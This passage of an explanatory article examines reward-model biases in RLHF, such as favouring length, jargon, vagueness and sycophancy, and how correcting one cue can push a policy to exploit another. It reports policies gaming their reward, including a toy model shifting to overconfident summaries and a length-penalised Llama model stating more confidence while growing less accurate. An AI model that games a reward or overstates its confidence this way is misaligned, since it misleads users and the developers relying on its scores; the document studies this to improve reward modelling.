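The researchers first measured how far reward models' preferences for these cues differed from people's. For each cue, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each question twice, for example first longer and then shorter, to get two versions that differed mainly in that cue. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the cues, while three of the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

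Four open reward models trained on the same comparisons disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4 per cent of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. They preferred the longer answer in 60 per cent of the length pairs, while people preferred it in 34 per cent.

Some of these preferences probably come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people chose the answer formatted as a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other answer was not a list. They chose the answer containing jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. The reward models seem to have turned this weak association with jargon into a much stronger preference.

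To correct the models, the researchers found training comparisons in which neither answer had a given cue. They had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer and left the chosen answer unchanged. This gave 500 to 1,000 new pairs per cue, and they trained a separate version of each model for each cue. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Cue | Preference for answers with the cue | Disagreement with people |
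|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose for lists and sycophancy, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy somewhat weaker, so reducing both moved the models away from people's preferences.

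The researchers' new pairs encourage overcorrection because the cue always appears in the losing answer. A reward model trained on them can learn that jargon is bad, when the aim was to teach it that jargon doesn't matter. If the association added a trivial copied sentence to rejected summaries only, its reward model might learn to penalize quotations. The association could reduce this risk by adding pairs in which the better summary quotes a motion whose exact wording matters.

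RewardBench scores hardly changed after retraining. The researchers call the benchmark a coarse measure of usefulness, and they didn't train any policies on the corrected models.

### When the policy finds another cue

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one cue from a reward can make a policy exploit another, which they call *reward bias substitution*. The policy is still trained to get a high score, so if the reward model also overvalues another cue, exploiting that cue may now be the easiest way to achieve that.

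Suppose the base model copies 10 per cent of its summaries. Another 9 per cent are in its own words but report every proposal as a firm decision. The remaining 81 per cent are in its own words and suitably cautious. The reward model gives copied summaries a score of 0.8, overconfident ones 0.4 and cautious ones 0. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best possible policy gives these proportions before and after the engineer subtracts 0.8 from copied summaries:

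| Kind of summary | Base model | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 10% | 98% | 2% |
| Overconfident | 9% | 2% | 84% |
| Cautious | 81% | under 1% | 14% |

Before the correction, the reward model scored copied text so much higher than other text that the policy wrote almost nothing else. An engineer who compared the original and corrected scores on a fixed set of summaries would find that the preference for copying had gone and that nothing else had changed, including the score for overconfidence.

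Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same request against one another. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward, and ran each version with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
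| Correct on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the larger penalty, the model gave shorter answers, was wrong more often on open questions and expressed more confidence in its answers. That confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they were before training, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change. The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, which make answers longer and which reward models already tend to score lower.

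The harm is clearer than its cause. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the penalty may also have damaged the answers more directly. The researchers didn't test whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence to earn its reward. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and results varied a lot across the four seeds with the larger penalty (the 95 per cent interval for accuracy on open questions runs from 29 to 52 per cent). Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

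They also retested the method of subtracting a fitted curve on five reward models, each picking the best of 64 answers to a request. Across all requests together, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But the models only had to choose between answers to the same request, and among those it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five models had switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The quality of the selected answers, measured by a length-adjusted win rate, fell for two models, rose slightly for two and stayed about the same for the fifth.

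A second method, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal numbers, did better. It raised the win rate for four of the five models. For the fifth, the corrected model's picks won only 46 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected model's picks.

To test whether a correction worked, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward, at least by picking the best of several outputs, then measuring both quality and the cues the correction didn't target. They suggest tracking length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum, and using two or more starting models. None of the 30 published works on correction they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

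If quality falls, the engineer can try a weaker correction. If half strength improves quality, the full correction went too far. If no choice of λ helps, the cue probably carried real information about quality.

### Correcting several cues together

One obvious approach is to correct all the known cues at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports an attempt with 500 new pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The reward model's disagreement with people fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, nearly as much as when it was trained on each cue separately. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 per cent.

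Shinoda and colleagues correct for five cues without retraining, including the share of an answer's words that also appear in the request, which is the closest of the five to copying. They look for units in the network whose activity rises or falls with a cue, then fix those units, under 2 per cent of the total, at their median values whenever the model scores an answer. For FsfairX, the correction hardly changed accuracy on either stylish or plain answers, so it avoided the trade-off partly by having very little effect. But when they used corrected reward models to choose training pairs, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all four experiments and the ordinary win rate rose in three.

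Other recent methods separate wanted from unwanted features inside the reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features that represent formatting, again without retraining. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports rewards that barely change with the length of a mathematical answer and are less sensitive to sycophancy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a method that reduced sycophancy in a test where researchers planted flattering phrases in the training data. It also notes that most alternatives are designed mainly to correct length bias.

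Correcting more cues leaves the policy fewer to exploit. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that even a good result after policy training only rules out the policy switching from one measured cue to another.

### Labels with nothing left to recover

All these corrections assume that the labels also contain the judgment the developer wanted. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset where this is doubtful. A person watches a video and picks the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and the two in a pair always come from different models.

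Yang and colleagues trained a simple regression to predict the choices using only the descriptions' lengths and the names of the models that wrote them. It scored 65.8 on a measure similar to percentage accuracy, while a seven-billion-parameter model given the video, sound and text scored 66.8. The larger model could have used the same information, because a simple word-counting program can identify which model wrote a description 99.5 per cent of the time. Always choosing the description from the model with the better overall record matches 66 per cent of the labels. On the other labels, trained judges still chose the description from the model with the better record 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

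The researchers then built a reward model like ODIN's, with one output for length, one for the writer's record and one for everything else. After they discarded the first two outputs, the text version scored 50.5, about the same as guessing.

This doesn't prove that people ignored the videos, because a model that describes emotions more accurately would also have a better record. Removing everything that correlates with the record would remove that accuracy too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stronger judges or new labels might recover more. But no correction could help if a label depended only on style.

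Suppose hurried labellers pick the copied summary when there is one and otherwise pick at random, while careful labellers pick the better of two equally copied summaries 80 per cent of the time. If a share q of the judgments is hurried, the better of two equally copied summaries wins with probability

0.5q + 0.8(1 − q)

At q = 0.3 this is 71 per cent, and a reward model can still learn from the careful judgments once the engineer has accounted for copying. At q = 1 it is 50 per cent, whatever the summaries contain. The labels would then be the same if every good summary were bad and every bad one good, so no method could use them to tell which summaries are better. The engineer would need another source of that information, such as new judgments.

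Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, they show that, under their assumptions about how the data arise, the factors behind intended preferences can in theory be identified even without a measure of the unwanted cue. But if the labellers' choices never depended on a factor such as coverage, identifying it doesn't show how much it should count.

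### Correct, relabel or leave alone

Another easy option is to discard the labels that look worst, but OpenAI's 2020 summarization team saw no improvement from leaving out less confident labels or those from the labellers who agreed least with the researchers.

A label that is right 60 per cent of the time still contains some information. On the team's own trend, discarding a third of the comparisons would lower accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. This result supports keeping noisy labels, but it is weaker evidence for keeping labels that share a shortcut. Filtering by confidence might even make a shortcut's effect worse, since a labeller who looks only for copied text may feel very sure of the answer.

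The association can choose what to do in three steps:

1. Compare the labellers' choices with the committee's on pairs where one summary copies much more than the other. If the two groups favour copying about equally, leave the labels alone, however noisy they are.
2. If labellers favour copying more, train a reward model only on pairs with about equal copying, and test it on similar pairs that the committee has judged. If it does no better than chance, relabel.
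3. If it does clearly better than chance, try a correction. Train a short policy run on the corrected reward, and have the committee compare its summaries with those from an uncorrected run, while the engineer checks for other cues. If no strength of correction improves the summaries, relabel.

The first step is done, because the audit found that labellers favoured copying 16 points more than the committee did. For the second step, suppose the committee judges 200 pairs and the reward model matches 130 of its choices, or 65 per cent. The standard error is 3.4 points, so this is well above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The labels therefore contain a good deal of information besides the shortcut, and a correction is worth trying. If the model had matched only 104 choices, or 52 per cent, the association would do better to spend its money on new labels.

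Relabelling can be limited to comparisons where one summary copied much more than the other, which made up 35 per cent of the audit. Out of 60,000 comparisons, that would be 21,000, and relabelling them would take 700 hours and cost $10,500 at $15 an hour. The 200 test judgments take less than seven hours, so it makes sense to do them first. If the reward model fails the test on equally copied pairs, relabelling only the unequally copied pairs won't be enough, because the labels on the equally copied pairs are uninformative too.
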